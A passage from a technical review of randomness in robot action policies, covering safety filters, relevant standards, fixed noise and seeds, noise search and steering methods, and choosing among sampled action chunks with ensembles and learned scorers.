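| Sorting | Diffusion | 77 | 80 | 67 | 0 |
| Handover | Diffusion | 100 | 97 | 32 | 0 |
| Handover | SmolVLA | 77 | 80 | 41 | 0 |
| Feeding | Diffusion | 63 | 63 | 85 | 0 |

Without the filter, every run violated the limit at some point. A violation means that contact above the energy limit was possible, given how fast the person might have moved, not that the robot hit someone. With the filter, there were no violations in 120 runs, and success hardly changed. That result alone only shows that the violation rate is below about 2.5% per run, so most of the confidence in the filter has to come from the proof.

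With these policies, changing the arm's path to avoid people works less well than slowing the arm down. On the sorting task, a control barrier function, a common method for changing the path, succeeded in 43% of runs, compared with 80% for PACS. It pushed the arm into positions that the demonstrations never covered, where the policy often failed to recover. Slowing down avoids this, particularly because Römer and colleagues gave the policy no information about speed, so its input is the same whether the arm is moving slowly or quickly.

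The proof holds only if the sensors locate the person within a known error, the person moves no faster than the assumed maximum, and the arm follows its commands closely. The measured feeding tests used a hole in a printed face as the mouth, and the researchers tried the task with a real person only as a demonstration. The filter also enforces only the limits that someone has written down. It would not stop a sampled action that gently pours boiling water onto the table, or one that sets a knife down where a child can reach it.

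The loss in performance can also be larger than in the table. In a simulated task of fitting a nut onto a peg, converting the policy's actions into a form the filter could use lowered success from 74% to 34%, even without the filter stopping the arm.

### When random draws help

If a planned motion is unsafe, a sampling policy can draw another for the same observation, while a deterministic policy would return the same motion again. Finding a safe motion this way takes four draws on average if a quarter of samples are safe, but 1,000 if only one in a thousand is. At a tenth of a second per draw, 1,000 draws would leave the robot standing still for 100 seconds.

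Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani (2026), in *CS-Pi*, speed this up for flow policies. Their example is a robot that must open a drawer without touching a wine glass that wasn't there during the demonstrations. The computer samples a chunk and finds the nearest chunk that satisfies the constraint, at distance δ. If δ is close to zero, the sample was already safe and the robot executes it. Otherwise the computer mixes new noise into the safe chunk and runs the policy again from flow time

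**n = k / (k + δ)**

where k is a setting. With k = 1, a small correction of 0.25 gives n = 0.8, so the policy only redoes the last fifth of the flow and the motion stays similar. A correction of 3 gives n = 0.25, which adds enough noise for the robot to switch from passing the glass on the left to passing it on the right. The loop repeats until a sample is safe or reaches a maximum number of attempts.

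On a simulated shelf with new obstacles, the method completed the task without a collision in 81% of runs. Executing the nearest safe chunk succeeded in only 55%, because that chunk often no longer completed the task. Steering the sample with a gradient succeeded in 32%. Bhattacharya and colleagues explain that when a policy could still go left or right, gradient steering evaluates the average of the two, which can go through the glass. On a real Franka arm, the new method succeeded in 55% of runs, against 40% for the nearest safe chunk.

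These figures combine safety with success, so the 19% failure rate on the shelf includes harmless failures. The rate is still too high for the method to replace an independent stop. If no sample passes within the allowed attempts, the robot can execute the nearest safe chunk, though it may then not finish the task.

### Standards and law

The two kinds of limit in PACS come from ISO/TS 15066:2016, a technical specification for robots that work close to people. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated this guidance into Part 2, which covers complete robot installations. The standard requires a risk assessment for each application and safety functions, such as monitored speed and protective stops, that are reliable enough for the risks they control. A robot that never takes the same path twice can meet such requirements as long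 as its safety functions don't rely on the path.

The EU Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, is due to replace the Machinery Directive in January 2027. It has specific rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy. Their control systems must not make them act beyond their defined task and movement space. Where relevant, the machines must communicate their planned actions to operators in a form they can understand. Manufacturers must also make it possible to record data about the decisions of software-based safety systems and keep it for a year. These rules address much the same concerns as the argument against random actions, that people need to anticipate what a machine will do and investigate what it did, but they require boundaries, communication and records rather than identical motions.

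It is debatable whether a policy whose weights stay fixed after training counts as self-evolving. Even if it doesn't, the manufacturer still has to assess and reduce the machine's risks. For a sampling policy, that means considering the motions it could plausibly sample as well as those seen in testing.

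## Fixed noise and seeds

A computer's random number generator keeps an internal state, and each draw computes a number and a new state from it. The seed sets the starting state, so the same seed gives the same sequence of numbers. Engineers who want a sampling policy to repeat itself usually start by fixing the seed, but they may want any of three things to repeat, and fixing the seed can't make all three do so.

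| What should repeat | What has to match | Is a seed enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The action chunk from one call | The observation, noise, network, sampler and arithmetic | Yes, if the rest already matches |
| A simulated episode | All of these at every call, plus the simulator's physics, graphics and timing | Yes, if the simulator repeats exactly |
| A physical run | All of the inputs to every call, which depend on the light, camera noise, object positions and wear in the joints | No |

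### One seed per episode or one per call

Each call to π0 uses 1,600 random numbers. If an engineer sets the seed once, at the start of an episode, the first call gets numbers 1 to 1,600 of the sequence, the next gets 1,601 to 3,200, and so on. So each call has different noise, as in normal operation, but another episode with the same seed gets the same series of noise vectors.

Setting the same seed again before every call does something else. Hugging Face's *Create reproducible pipelines*, a guide to software for diffusion models, uses this method to make an image generator produce the same picture twice. In a robot's control loop, it gives the policy numbers 1 to 1,600 at every call, so one constant noise vector w shapes the whole episode:

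**action = F(observation, w)**

If every chunk of actions uses the same noise, the policy is a deterministic function of what the robot observes. An engineer could accidentally cause this by setting the seed inside the function that generates a chunk instead of before the loop that calls it.

A constant noise vector changes the robot's behaviour because a good or bad draw lasts for the whole episode. Suppose a task takes ten calls, all ten need a good draw, and 98% of noise vectors are good whatever the observation. With fresh noise, the robot succeeds in 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, of episodes. With a constant vector, it succeeds every time for 98% of vectors. But if the robot can retry and needs only one good draw in ten, and 20% of vectors are good, it succeeds in 89% of episodes with fresh noise and never succeeds with 80% of constant vectors.

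At least one released policy, the world-action model DreamZero-14B, has a sampler that reuses one draw of video noise at every call. In the tests for LoRN, a method described below, Liu and colleagues compared this sampler with drawing new video noise at each call. The table shows success rates in percent on four simulated tasks.

| Task | One constant draw | New draw at every call |
|---|---|---|
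| Mustard into the left bin | 65.8 | 77.5 |
| Marker into a mug | 25.0 | 41.7 |
| Butter above raisins | 41.7 | 51.7 |
| Yellow block onto red block | 49.2 | 30.0 |

The released version ran 120 episodes per task. If the other version ran about as many, the differences on the marker and stacking tasks are too large to be due to chance, and each version did better on one of the two tasks.

### What breaks a replay

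A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, but which part of the sequence each call gets depends on the program. Suppose 50 episodes run in a row from one seed. If a small change to the policy makes episode 3 finish one call earlier, every later episode starts 1,600 numbers earlier in the sequence and gets different noise. The noise can also change when several simulated robots share a generator and draw from it in a different order. Deriving a separate seed from the episode number and call number avoids both problems, because each call then gets its own noise regardless of what happened earlier.

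Other parts of the program may also draw random numbers. Many robot policies run on the software library PyTorch, whose documentation, *Reproducibility* (2026), notes that Python and the NumPy library have their own generators, which need their own seeds.

When the robot moves while the policy computes, differences in computation time can change its later actions even if the noise is fixed. If a calculation that normally takes three control steps takes four because the processor is busy, the arm switches to the new chunk one step late, and the next camera image shows it in a slightly different place. With real-time chunking, recent delays also determine how much of the old chunk the new one must follow, so a slow calculation can change the next chunk directly. A simulator can avoid this variation by pausing or imposing a fixed delay, but a physical arm is subject to whatever delays occur.

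Rounding is a subtler cause. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding 4 + 4 first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A graphics processor may add numbers in a different order depending on its model and software. PyTorch also has an optional feature that times several versions of a calculation and keeps the fastest, which may differ between runs even on the same machine.

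Engineers can turn this feature off and require deterministic algorithms, though this usually slows the computation. Even then, PyTorch doesn't guarantee identical results across software releases, types of machine, or between a CPU and a GPU. A CPU and a GPU can produce different random numbers from the same seed, so Hugging Face generates the noise on the CPU and then moves it to the GPU. This makes the results much closer, but they don't always match exactly.

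Running a trained policy is easier to repeat exactly than training one. PyTorch lists four implementations of attention, a central operation in Transformers. All four can run the forward pass deterministically, but three are nondeterministic by default in the backward pass, which training requires. Real-time chunking also uses a backward pass to correct each chunk, so it could lose the exact repeatability that the plain policy has.

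Rounding differences are usually too small to see in a single chunk. In the two-action flow described earlier, they change the route only if the starting noise lies almost exactly on the boundary between left and right. A rounding error equivalent to moving the noise by one ten-millionth would flip about one draw in 25 million. With the less precise 16-bit numbers that speed up large models, an error equivalent to 0.001 is plausible, which would flip about one draw in 2,500. Over a long task, the control loop can also amplify differences too small to flip a draw.

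On a physical robot, camera noise alone makes the first observation differ between runs. An engineer can still replay the policy calls by feeding the policy the recorded observations and sampling noise. This reproduces the commands the robot received, but doesn't show how the arm and objects would move if the robot executed them again.

### Searching for a good constant vector

Patil and colleagues use constant noise deliberately. They call each candidate vector a lottery ticket, and one that beats fresh noise a golden ticket. Their search leaves the policy's weights alone and needs only a way to supply the noise and score the result:

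1. Draw candidate vectors from a standard Gaussian.
2. Run the policy with each candidate from the same small set of starting states, using that vector at every call.
3. Keep the vector with the highest average reward.
4. Compare it with fresh noise on starting states that the search didn't use.

This is random search. They also tried the cross-entropy method, which repeats the process in rounds. After each round, it moves the centre and spread of the Gaussian towards those of the best candidates, so the next candidates resemble them. To save robot time, the search can test every candidate on a few starts, then continue testing only the better candidates.

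The new starting states in the last step are essential because the top score among many candidates is partly due to luck. If 1,000 vectors all had a true success rate of 80% and each was tested from five starts, about 328 would succeed every time. Some searches tested more than 1,000 vectors from only three to five starts each.

The best vector beat fresh noise on 46 of 51 tasks. The table shows average success rates in percent on new starting states.

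| Benchmark | Tasks | Fresh noise | Best constant vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cube picking | 1 | 38.5 | 96.0 |
| Robomimic | 4 | 46.0 | 63.1 |
| LIBERO-Object | 10 | 92.0 | 100 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 10 | 81.6 | 95.2 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 10 | 80.4 | 93.8 |
| SimplerEnv | 7 | 63.0 | 93.4 |
| DexMimicGen, two-armed tasks | 5 | 74.2 | 80.3 |
| Physical Franka arm | 4 | 57.5 | 88.5 |

Fixed noise tied with fresh noise on three of the other five tasks, where fresh noise already succeeded every time, and did worse on the remaining two. On Robomimic's Square task, the best vector found scored 42.6%, compared with 52.2% for fresh noise.

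The count of 46 is probably a little high. It includes gains as small as from 98% to 100%, and it uses the best vector found for each task, while a single search can do worse. On SimplerEnv's task of putting a carrot on a plate, three searches produced vectors that scored 78.7%, 51.3% and 93.0%, while fresh noise scored 72%. On its task of putting a spoon on a towel, three searches averaged 79.9%, slightly below the 82% for fresh noise, although the best vector reached about 90%. Still, most of the large gains are far too big to be due to chance.

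The searches on the physical arm were short, as this table shows:

| Task | Fresh noise (%) | Best vector (%) | Test runs | Vectors tried | Search runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block | 80 | 98 | 50 | 6 | 150 |
| Assemble a piston | 60 | 88 | 25 | 22 | 61 |
| Pick up a banana | 50 | 68 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Push a cup | 40 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

The block search took about half an hour and also found the vector that succeeded only 2 times in 50. The banana result is the least certain, since a gain of 18 points over 50 runs could be due to chance.

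Patil and colleagues tested 400 constant vectors in simulated cube picking, each from 50 starting states, and success rates varied just as widely, from about 5% to nearly 100%. The vectors also affected speed. The average length of a successful episode ranged from about 180 to 220 steps, depending on the vector. An engineer could therefore keep several good vectors and switch between a faster one and a more reliable one.

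In the obstacle task, 300 constant vectors produced many routes, although the demonstrations covered only two. Many vectors steered the arm past the first obstacle on the same side, but only a few of those also steered it to a particular side at the third row. The researchers had recorded the routes, so they could rank the same vectors for a different preferred route without running the robot again.

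Good vectors were rare for some policies and common for others. Only 2.5% of 200 random vectors beat fresh noise for a small diffusion policy on Robomimic's Can task, while more than half did for π0 on one LIBERO task. As in the ten-call example above, the difference could depend on whether the robot needs every draw to be good or just one, but these experiments don't test this.

### When the task changes

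A noise vector that works well on one task can fail completely on another with the same policy. With SmolVLA on LIBERO-Goal, one vector succeeded in every episode on two tasks and in none on four others. For each set of ten tasks, the table compares fresh noise with the reported vector that had the best average. The last column shows the task where that vector fell furthest below fresh noise.

| LIBERO set | Fresh noise, average (%) | Best single vector, average (%) | Largest loss |
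|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 81.6 | 79.0 | 68% to 18% |
| Object | 92.0 | 80.0 | 76% to 16% |
| Spatial | 80.4 | 77.8 | 58% to 24% |

None of these vectors beat fresh noise across a whole set of tasks, but each was chosen for a single task. Searching for one vector that works on several tasks can help. In SimplerEnv, one such vector raised the average success rate for opening and closing a drawer from 74.5% to 97.8%.

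For a robot that takes spoken commands, a constant noise vector is therefore specific to a particular task. If someone asks for a different object and the noise stays the same, the success rate could drop sharply, even though the policy can do the new task well with newly sampled noise.

### Why zero noise can be harmless

In Pan and colleagues' tests, setting the noise to zero lowered success by at most 2 percentage points. This seems hard to reconcile with success rates that range from about 5% to nearly 100% depending on the constant noise vector. Patil and colleagues have no mechanistic explanation for why their search works and leave that to future research. The following account is an inference from the two sets of results.

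Zero is the centre of the noise distribution, and a random vector lies well away from it. If a policy has learned one Gaussian cluster of grasps with a standard deviation of 2 mm, zero noise gives the average grasp every time. A constant noise value of 1.5 shifts every grasp 3 mm in the same direction. Fresh noise shifts each grasp differently, so the shifts partly cancel, and their average over 20 draws is only about 0.4 mm.

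A constant shift could correct a policy's error or make it worse. If the policy always grasps 3 mm too far left, a noise vector that shifts the grasp 3 mm right corrects the error, and one that shifts it 3 mm left doubles it. Zero noise would leave the error unchanged. This would explain why some constant vectors do much better than fresh noise, others do much worse, and zero does about the same. *ε̃* found that the same noise vector shifts actions in similar directions under different conditions, which gives this explanation some support.

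The policies may also matter. On two of the three tasks in Pan and colleagues' test, the policy succeeded at least 97% of the time with fresh noise, which suggests that small shifts in its actions rarely matter there. The simulated cube-picking policies averaged 38.5%, so a shift of a few millimetres may have been enough to decide whether they succeeded. Running zero noise and a few hundred constant vectors through the same trained network would distinguish between these explanations.

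Zero noise may not work for every policy. In the two-action flow, it sends the robot midway between the routes. The world-action model Cosmos3-Edge tolerated only a 5% change in the scale of its video noise, so it would very likely fail if that noise were zero.

### Choosing noise from the observation

*Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network, called an actor, to choose the noise based on the current observation instead of using the same vector in every situation. The method, DSRL, leaves the robot policy unchanged. The actor picks a noise vector, the policy turns it into an action chunk, the robot carries it out, and reinforcement learning adjusts the actor according to whether the task succeeds.

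DSRL can learn quickly because the robot policy already turns most noise into sensible movements, so the actor only has to learn which movements to prefer. Because different noise vectors can produce almost the same action, one version also estimates how good each action is and applies that estimate to every noise vector that would produce it, including ones the robot has never tried.

DSRL works poorly when it has too many noise values to choose. For π0, it chooses 32 values and repeats them for all 50 actions in the chunk. Patil and colleagues found that DSRL failed to improve π0 when it chose all 1,600 values separately. When it repeated 32 values, it needed about as many simulated episodes as a random search for a constant noise vector.

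LoRN (low-rank noise steering), from Liu and colleagues, tackles this problem for much larger noise inputs. Its actor outputs 32 numbers for Cosmos3-Edge, and a fixed random matrix turns them into a direction d in the space of all 506,880 video-noise values. The method then mixes that direction with ordinary noise:

**z = √(1 − s²) · ε + s · √N · d**

Here ε is Gaussian noise, N is the number of values and d has length 1. The strength s runs from 0, which gives ordinary noise, to 1, which gives only the actor's choice. The two parts contribute (1 − s²)N and s²N to the average squared length. These add up to N at any strength, so the noise keeps the same length as in training. When Liu and colleagues simply added the actor's choice to ordinary noise, at a maximum strength of 0.9, the result was about 1.7 times too long and Cosmos3-Edge never succeeded on either task they tried.

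They steered the video noise because it influenced the robot's movements more than the action noise did. In the three world-action models they tested, redrawing the video noise changed the actions 3.3 to 6.1 times as much as redrawing the action noise. Fixing only the action noise of such a model would therefore leave the larger source of variation in place.

Across ten combinations of model and simulated task, average success was 43.0% without steering, 50.1% when DSRL steered the action noise and 69.2% when LoRN steered the video noise. The comparison combines the effects of the method and the choice of noise. The results on physical robots, all with steered action noise, were:

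| Method | Policy and task | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSRL | Diffusion policy, cube into a bowl | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| DSRL | π0, turn on a toaster | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| DSRL | π0, spoon onto a plate | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| LoRN | GR00T N1.7, cube into a bowl | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| LoRN | GR00T N1.7, marker into a cup | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| LoRN | Fine-tuned π0.5, cube from one arm to the other and into a bowl | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

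The DSRL actors learned from roughly 40 to 80 episodes on the physical robot, while the LoRN actors trained only in simulation. With so few test runs, the spoon result could be luck. DSRL succeeded 4 times out of 10 on each of the two GR00T tasks, so these trials can't show which method is better.

Choosing the noise to suit the situation often helps. When Liu and colleagues hid the observation from LoRN's actor, success fell by 2 to 4 points on two tasks and by 21 to 64 points on five others. The actor could still learn one favourable setting for the whole task, much like a search for a constant vector, but it also mixed in ordinary noise.

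Learned noise doesn't necessarily make a policy deterministic. At any strength below 1, LoRN mixes in ordinary noise, which most of its versions redraw at every call. The actor's own output was also random in most of the tests. These methods are meant to raise the success rate, and a robot using them may still move differently from run to run.

### What repeatability is useful for

Fixed noise is most useful in debugging. An engineer can take the observation and noise from a call that went wrong, change one thing, such as how the program crops the camera image, and compare the new chunk with the original. With fresh noise, some of the difference would come from the new draw. To check a software update that shouldn't affect behaviour, the engineer can run a few thousand recorded calls through the old and new versions with the same noise and look for chunks that differ by more than rounding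 would explain.

In evaluation, fixing the seed lets other people reproduce a score but doesn't make it more precise. Repeating a simulated test with the same seeds adds no new information if the simulator is deterministic. Using the same seeds for two policies can make a comparison fairer if both respond to the noise in similar ways. But a retrained network may turn the same noise vector into a different motion, so a draw that helps one policy may not help the other.

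An evaluation must also use noise the same way the deployed robot will. If the test program accidentally resets the seed at every call, it measures how well the policy performs with a single noise vector. For the block-picking policy, this mistake could have produced a score of 98% or 4%, depending on the vector, when the robot would succeed 80% of the time in normal use.

For an audit, the noise itself is a better record than the seed. A seed takes only a few bytes, but recovering the noise from it years later requires the same generator and the same order of draws. Even with a copy of the noise, the investigator needs the policy's weights, the observations and compatible software, and should expect small rounding differences on new hardware. The record should include the noise even when the weights haven't changed, because a different constant noise vector alone can change how often the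 robot succeeds.

Determinism can also keep a robot from recovering after a mistake. If an arm misses a grasp and returns to almost the same position, a constant noise vector may make it miss in almost the same way, while fresh noise might produce a better attempt. Patil and colleagues list deterministic rollouts among the limitations of their method.

A higher success rate also doesn't make a constant vector safe. The searches on the physical arm rewarded only success at the end of the run, so they could have favoured a vector that makes the arm pick up the block more often but press harder on the table. The method accepts any reward, so an engineer could subtract points for excessive force. But the cup and banana searches tested each vector in only five runs, and a vector that causes a dangerous collision in one run out of a hundred would complete five runs without a dangerous collision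 about 95% of the time.

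## Ensembles and choosing among samples

A constant noise vector ties the robot to one draw, whether good or bad. The computer can instead draw several action chunks for the same observation and turn them into one. People use the word ensemble for quite different ways of doing this:

- averaging several samples from one policy
- averaging the outputs of separately trained policies
- drawing several samples from one policy and executing one of them

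Averaging can produce an action that none of the samples contained, while selection executes one sample unchanged.

### Averaging samples from one policy

If samples are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, the mean of N samples has a standard deviation of

**σ / √N**

For grasps with 2 mm of scatter, averaging 16 samples reduces the scatter to 0.5 mm. Halving it again takes 64.

Now suppose the policy passes an obstacle on the left (−1) or the right (+1) equally often. One sample has a standard deviation of 1, while the mean of 16 samples has a standard deviation of 0.25 around 0, where the obstacle stands. If the two routes pass 20 cm to either side of the obstacle's centre, the mean is within 10 cm of the centre in 98% of cases. All 16 samples agree on a side only about once in 33,000 tries. Averaging makes the runs much more alike, but nearly all of them end in a collision.

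As the number of samples N grows, their mean approaches the action that squared-error regression tries to predict, but averaging takes many times as much computation. Averaging does little harm when the samples form one cluster. In one such case, Pan and colleagues executed the mean of 64 samples and lost at most 4 percentage points.

Averaging can't remove an error that all the samples share. If that error is b, the mean squared error of the averaged action is

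**b² + σ²/N**

and only the second term shrinks. Suppose a policy grasps 3 mm too far left on average, with 2 mm of scatter. If the gripper tolerates errors of up to 2.5 mm, a single sample succeeds 40% of the time and the mean of 16 samples only 16%, because the scatter sometimes cancelled the error. With a tolerance of 3.5 mm, averaging raises success from 60% to 84%. In both cases the outcome becomes easier to predict, but it improves only in the second.

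### Averaging across time and across models

VLA-0 is a vision-language-action model that outputs its actions as text. Goyal, Hadfield and colleagues (2025) report in *VLA-0* that "ensemble prediction", the same temporal ensembling that ACT uses, raised success on LIBERO by 2 points, to 94.7%. The averaged predictions come from different observations, so the gain doesn't show what averaging several random draws from one observation would do. Goyal and colleagues did not use ensembling on their physical robot, where it would have needed eight copies of the model running at once. They report only success rates, so the effect on run-to-run variation is unknown.

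Averaging separately trained policies could reduce a different kind of error, the part that depends on the training seed. If M networks have errors of the same size σ and every pair has correlation ρ, their mean has a variance of

**σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]**

Networks trained on the same demonstrations probably share many errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five networks reduces the standard deviation of the error to 77% of a single network's, and adding more networks can't reduce it below about 71%.

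Separately trained networks can also differ in ways that make their average useless. Of the four SmolVLA models that Cowling trained with different seeds, one always started moving and the others often kept still. If one network commands a 10 mm movement and three command none, the average is 2.5 mm. None of the methods tested below averages separately trained policies, so the case for doing so with robots rests mostly on arithmetic. Five networks would also take about five times the memory and computation of one.

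### KDPE: executing the most typical sample

Rosasco, Ceola and colleagues (2025), in *KDPE*, choose among a diffusion policy's samples without training anything new. They use kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on each sample and adds up the bumps. The total is high where many samples lie close together. At each call:

1. The computer draws 100 noise vectors and denoises them in parallel into 100 trajectories.
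2. It takes the eighth action from each trajectory, which is the last one the robot will execute before the next call.
3. It compares each of these actions with all the others and computes a density.
4. The robot executes the first eight actions of the trajectory with the highest density.

Leaving out a constant, the density for trajectory i is

**D_i = Σ_j exp(−½ · [d_ij²/0.05² + θ_ij²/0.25² + g_ij²/1²])**

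Here d_ij is the distance between two gripper positions, θ_ij is the rotation angle between the two gripper orientations, and g_ij is the difference in how far the gripper is open. The constants 0.05, 0.25 and 1 set how quickly each bump falls off. If distances are in metres, two actions that differ only in position contribute 0.61 to each other's density when they are 5 cm apart and 0.01 when they are 15 cm apart.

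The angle needs its own treatment because rotations wrap around. Orientations of 359° and 1° are only 2° apart, but plain subtraction gives 358°.

KDPE executes one of the policy's samples, so it never averages the two routes around the obstacle. If the policy goes left 60% of the time and the clusters are equally tight, the left cluster is usually larger among 100 samples, so KDPE goes left about 98% of the time. With an even split, either cluster is equally likely to be larger, so the robot still goes left on half its runs.

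KDPE should also reduce scatter within a cluster, but less than averaging would. For a bell-shaped cluster with equal spread in all six dimensions (three for position and three for rotation), the most central of 100 samples is about 40% as far from the centre as a typical sample, while the mean of 100 samples would be 10% as far.

Rosasco and colleagues tested KDPE with a convolutional network (CNN) and a Transformer on seven simulated tasks, three of which have two sets of demonstrations. They also executed the least typical sample as a check. The table shows some of the success rates in percent, but the averages cover all ten sets of demonstrations.

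| Task | CNN, random sample | CNN, densest | CNN, least dense | Transformer, random sample | Transformer, densest | Transformer, least dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, skilled demonstrators | 93.0 | 92 | 83 | 84.0 | 88 | 84 |
| Square, mixed demonstrators | 83.0 | 86 | 49 | 73.0 | 83 | 65 |
| Tool-Hang | 62.0 | 76 | 7 | 61.3 | 66 | 2 |
| Coffee | 85.0 | 88 | 85 | 91.7 | 91 | 93 |
| Stack | 80.7 | 85 | 72 | 73.7 | 72 | 61 |
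| Assembly | 54.3 | 61 | 40 | 23.3 | 23 | 23 |
| Average | 84.9 | 88.2 | 71.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 | 71.3 |

The average gain with the CNN is probably real, but chance could explain the gain with the Transformer. KDPE did worse than random sampling in four of the 20 combinations of network and demonstrations, by less than 2 points each time. It helped most on Tool-Hang, where executing unusual samples led to very poor results. On Coffee, even the least typical samples did about as well as random ones.

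KDPE also did slightly better than random sampling on a physical Franka arm, but the differences are too small to be conclusive. It picked up a toy in 48 of 50 attempts, against 45 for random sampling, and a sponge in 45 of 50, against 44. It sorted cubes in 44 of 100 attempts, against 41, and made coffee in 7 of 10, against 6. Rosasco and colleagues also noticed smoother motion with KDPE, but did not measure it.

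The KDPE paper reports three runs of random sampling in each simulated setting but only one of KDPE, because the noise was fixed across experiments and KDPE always picks the same trajectory from the same 100 candidates. A deployed robot would draw 100 new candidates at each call, so its choice could change. The paper does not measure how much KDPE's results vary between runs with different noise.

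A version of KDPE that estimated the density of whole trajectories scored 84.2% with the CNN and 78.6% with the Transformer, no better than random sampling. Rosasco and colleagues suggest that 100 samples are too few to estimate a density with so many dimensions. They also warn that KDPE can discard an unusual trajectory that would have got the robot out of an unfamiliar situation.

### Learned scorers

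The most typical sample isn't always the best one. If most demonstrators released an object too early, the most typical sample may do so too. A learned scorer, also called a verifier or value function, instead estimates how good a candidate action is given the observation.

In *Steering Your Generalists*, Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024) trained a model to score actions, using reinforcement learning on recorded demonstrations and treating the last three steps of each as success. Their method, V-GPS, draws up to 50 actions from a policy and executes one with a high score. In 20 trials on each of six tasks with a physical arm, it raised the average success rate of Octo, an open-source diffusion policy, from 24% to 44%. In simulation, choosing randomly among Octo's samples gave no improvement, and using the scores to choose among a random policy's actions gave no successes.

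More samples don't always help. The table shows success rates (%) on a simulated task, putting an aubergine in a basket, with scorers trained with either IQL or Cal-QL.

| Samples per step | IQL scorer | Cal-QL scorer |
|---|---|---|
| No scorer | 49 | 49 |
| 10 | 59 | 77 |
| 30 | 47 | 81 |
| 50 | 42 | 84 |
| 100 | 35 | 63 |

A larger set of candidates is more likely to include a bad action with a mistakenly high score, which the robot then executes. With the IQL scorer, choosing the highest-scoring of 100 actions was worse than using no scorer. Cal-QL lowers the scores of actions unlike those in the training data, which probably explains why it handled more candidates.

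RoboMonkey, from Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025), uses little compute to make extra candidates. It draws five actions from OpenVLA at a temperature of 1, fits a Gaussian to their movements, and draws 16 candidates from that Gaussian. All 16 use the majority gripper state, open or closed, of the original five. A scorer with 7 billion parameters then picks one. In 40 trials of unfamiliar tasks with a physical arm, success rose from 35% to 60%. V-GPS reached 30% on the same tasks, so its scorer did not help OpenVLA there. On LIBERO-Long, RoboMonkey raised success from 49.8% to 56.5%.

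Voting suits a gripper because averaging open and closed commands can leave it half-open, which would be useless. If each sample closes the gripper with probability 0.8, the majority of five closes it 94% of the time. Fitting one Gaussian to the movements is riskier. If the five actions split between −1 and +1 to avoid an obstacle at 0, a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 puts 38% of the new candidates within 0.5 of the obstacle, and the robot depends on the scorer to reject them.

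Kwok and colleagues also found that a perfect scorer choosing from 10,000 samples would reduce the distance to the demonstrator's action by 59%. Their own scorer reduced it by 21% with 64 samples, and the V-GPS scorer reduced it by 6%.

Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, draw only two samples from π0.5 and choose between them using a scorer with under a million parameters. The scorer learns from the policy's own rollouts, labelled only as successes or failures, and needs separate training for each task. In simulation, success rose from 78.8% to 82.3%, which could be due to chance. Choosing randomly between the two samples gave 77.5%. The gain was much clearer on a physical Franka arm, from 67 successes in 150 trials to 101. In some trials where a soft toy started farther away, the robot without the scorer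 closed its gripper before reaching the toy, while the robot with the scorer kept approaching before closing it.

Scoring each chunk separately can make successive chunks inconsistent. Bidirectional Decoding addresses this by comparing new samples with the previous plan. *Looking Back to Move Forward* (2026) criticises existing scorers for not accounting for this problem and gives its own scorer a summary of recent observations and actions. Hsieh and colleagues give their scorer a similar history, and it averaged 82.3% in simulation with the history and 80.3% without it.

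*Verify, Act, Distill* (Hiratsuka, Yamamori and Morimoto, 2026) draws eight chunks from SmolVLA, scores them, and executes an average that gives better-scoring chunks more weight. In simulation on LIBERO, this raised success from 54.1% to 76.4% for a partly trained policy and from 83.2% to 90.4% for one trained twice as long. The method works more like selection than averaging, because the formula gives the best-scoring chunk roughly 70% of the weight on average if the scores follow a bell curve.

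### The policy's own confidence

A policy that generates action tokens can rank its samples without a separate scorer. *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) compares the policy's token probabilities with those it gives when the instruction, the robot's joint positions or both are masked. The method treats a large difference as confidence, because it suggests that the action depends on the masked information. Diffusion and flow policies don't output such probabilities, so they can't use this measure directly.

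A policy's confidence may also be a weak predictor of safety. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) measured how well different signals tracked violations of safety limits. When the candidates came from adding Gaussian noise to an action, the policy's confidence and the disagreement between candidates correlated with violations at only 0.05 and 0.01 in absolute value, while both correlated with the amount of added noise at 0.98. When the candidates came from temperature sampling, the correlations with violations rose to 0.25 and 0.20. A predictor trained to recognise violations reached about 0.4 with either sampling method, which accounts for only about 16% of the variation.

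### When every sample is wrong

Choosing among samples works only if at least one of them is good. If each sample independently has a 20% chance of being good, eight samples include a good one 83% of the time. If the samples are near-copies, so that all are good or all are bad, the chance stays at 20% no matter how many there are.

*Flow-Support-Weighted Proposals for Test-Time Verified VLA Policies* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) argues that flow policies trained on one set of tasks are limited by "proposal contraction", meaning that their repeated samples barely differ. Its training method makes the samples vary more. A team that scores several samples and picks one may therefore want more randomness in the policy, at least until a sample is selected.

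Samples are more likely to share errors in unfamiliar conditions. On the disturbed tasks of LIBERO-Plus, the weighted average of eight chunks raised success only from 20.9% to 25.6%, either because the eight rarely included a good chunk or because the scorer did not rate it highly. In a related test on 140 of these tasks, Hiratsuka and colleagues found that the robot failed all ten attempts on 66. KDPE does not help when its 100 samples share a mistake, because they form a dense cluster around it.

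Changing the policy's input can correct an error that more noise would not. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026) rewords the instruction in several ways and samples actions for each version. An ensemble of scorers then finds the wording whose actions score best on average and picks one of those actions. Combining scorers can reduce individual scoring errors, but all the actions still come from one policy.

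### Whether the runs become more alike

None of these studies reports how often repeated runs from the same start had different outcomes, with and without its method. Hsieh and colleagues came closest by testing the same 50 simulated starts per task three times, but each repeat also used a newly trained scorer, and they report only the spread in overall success rates.

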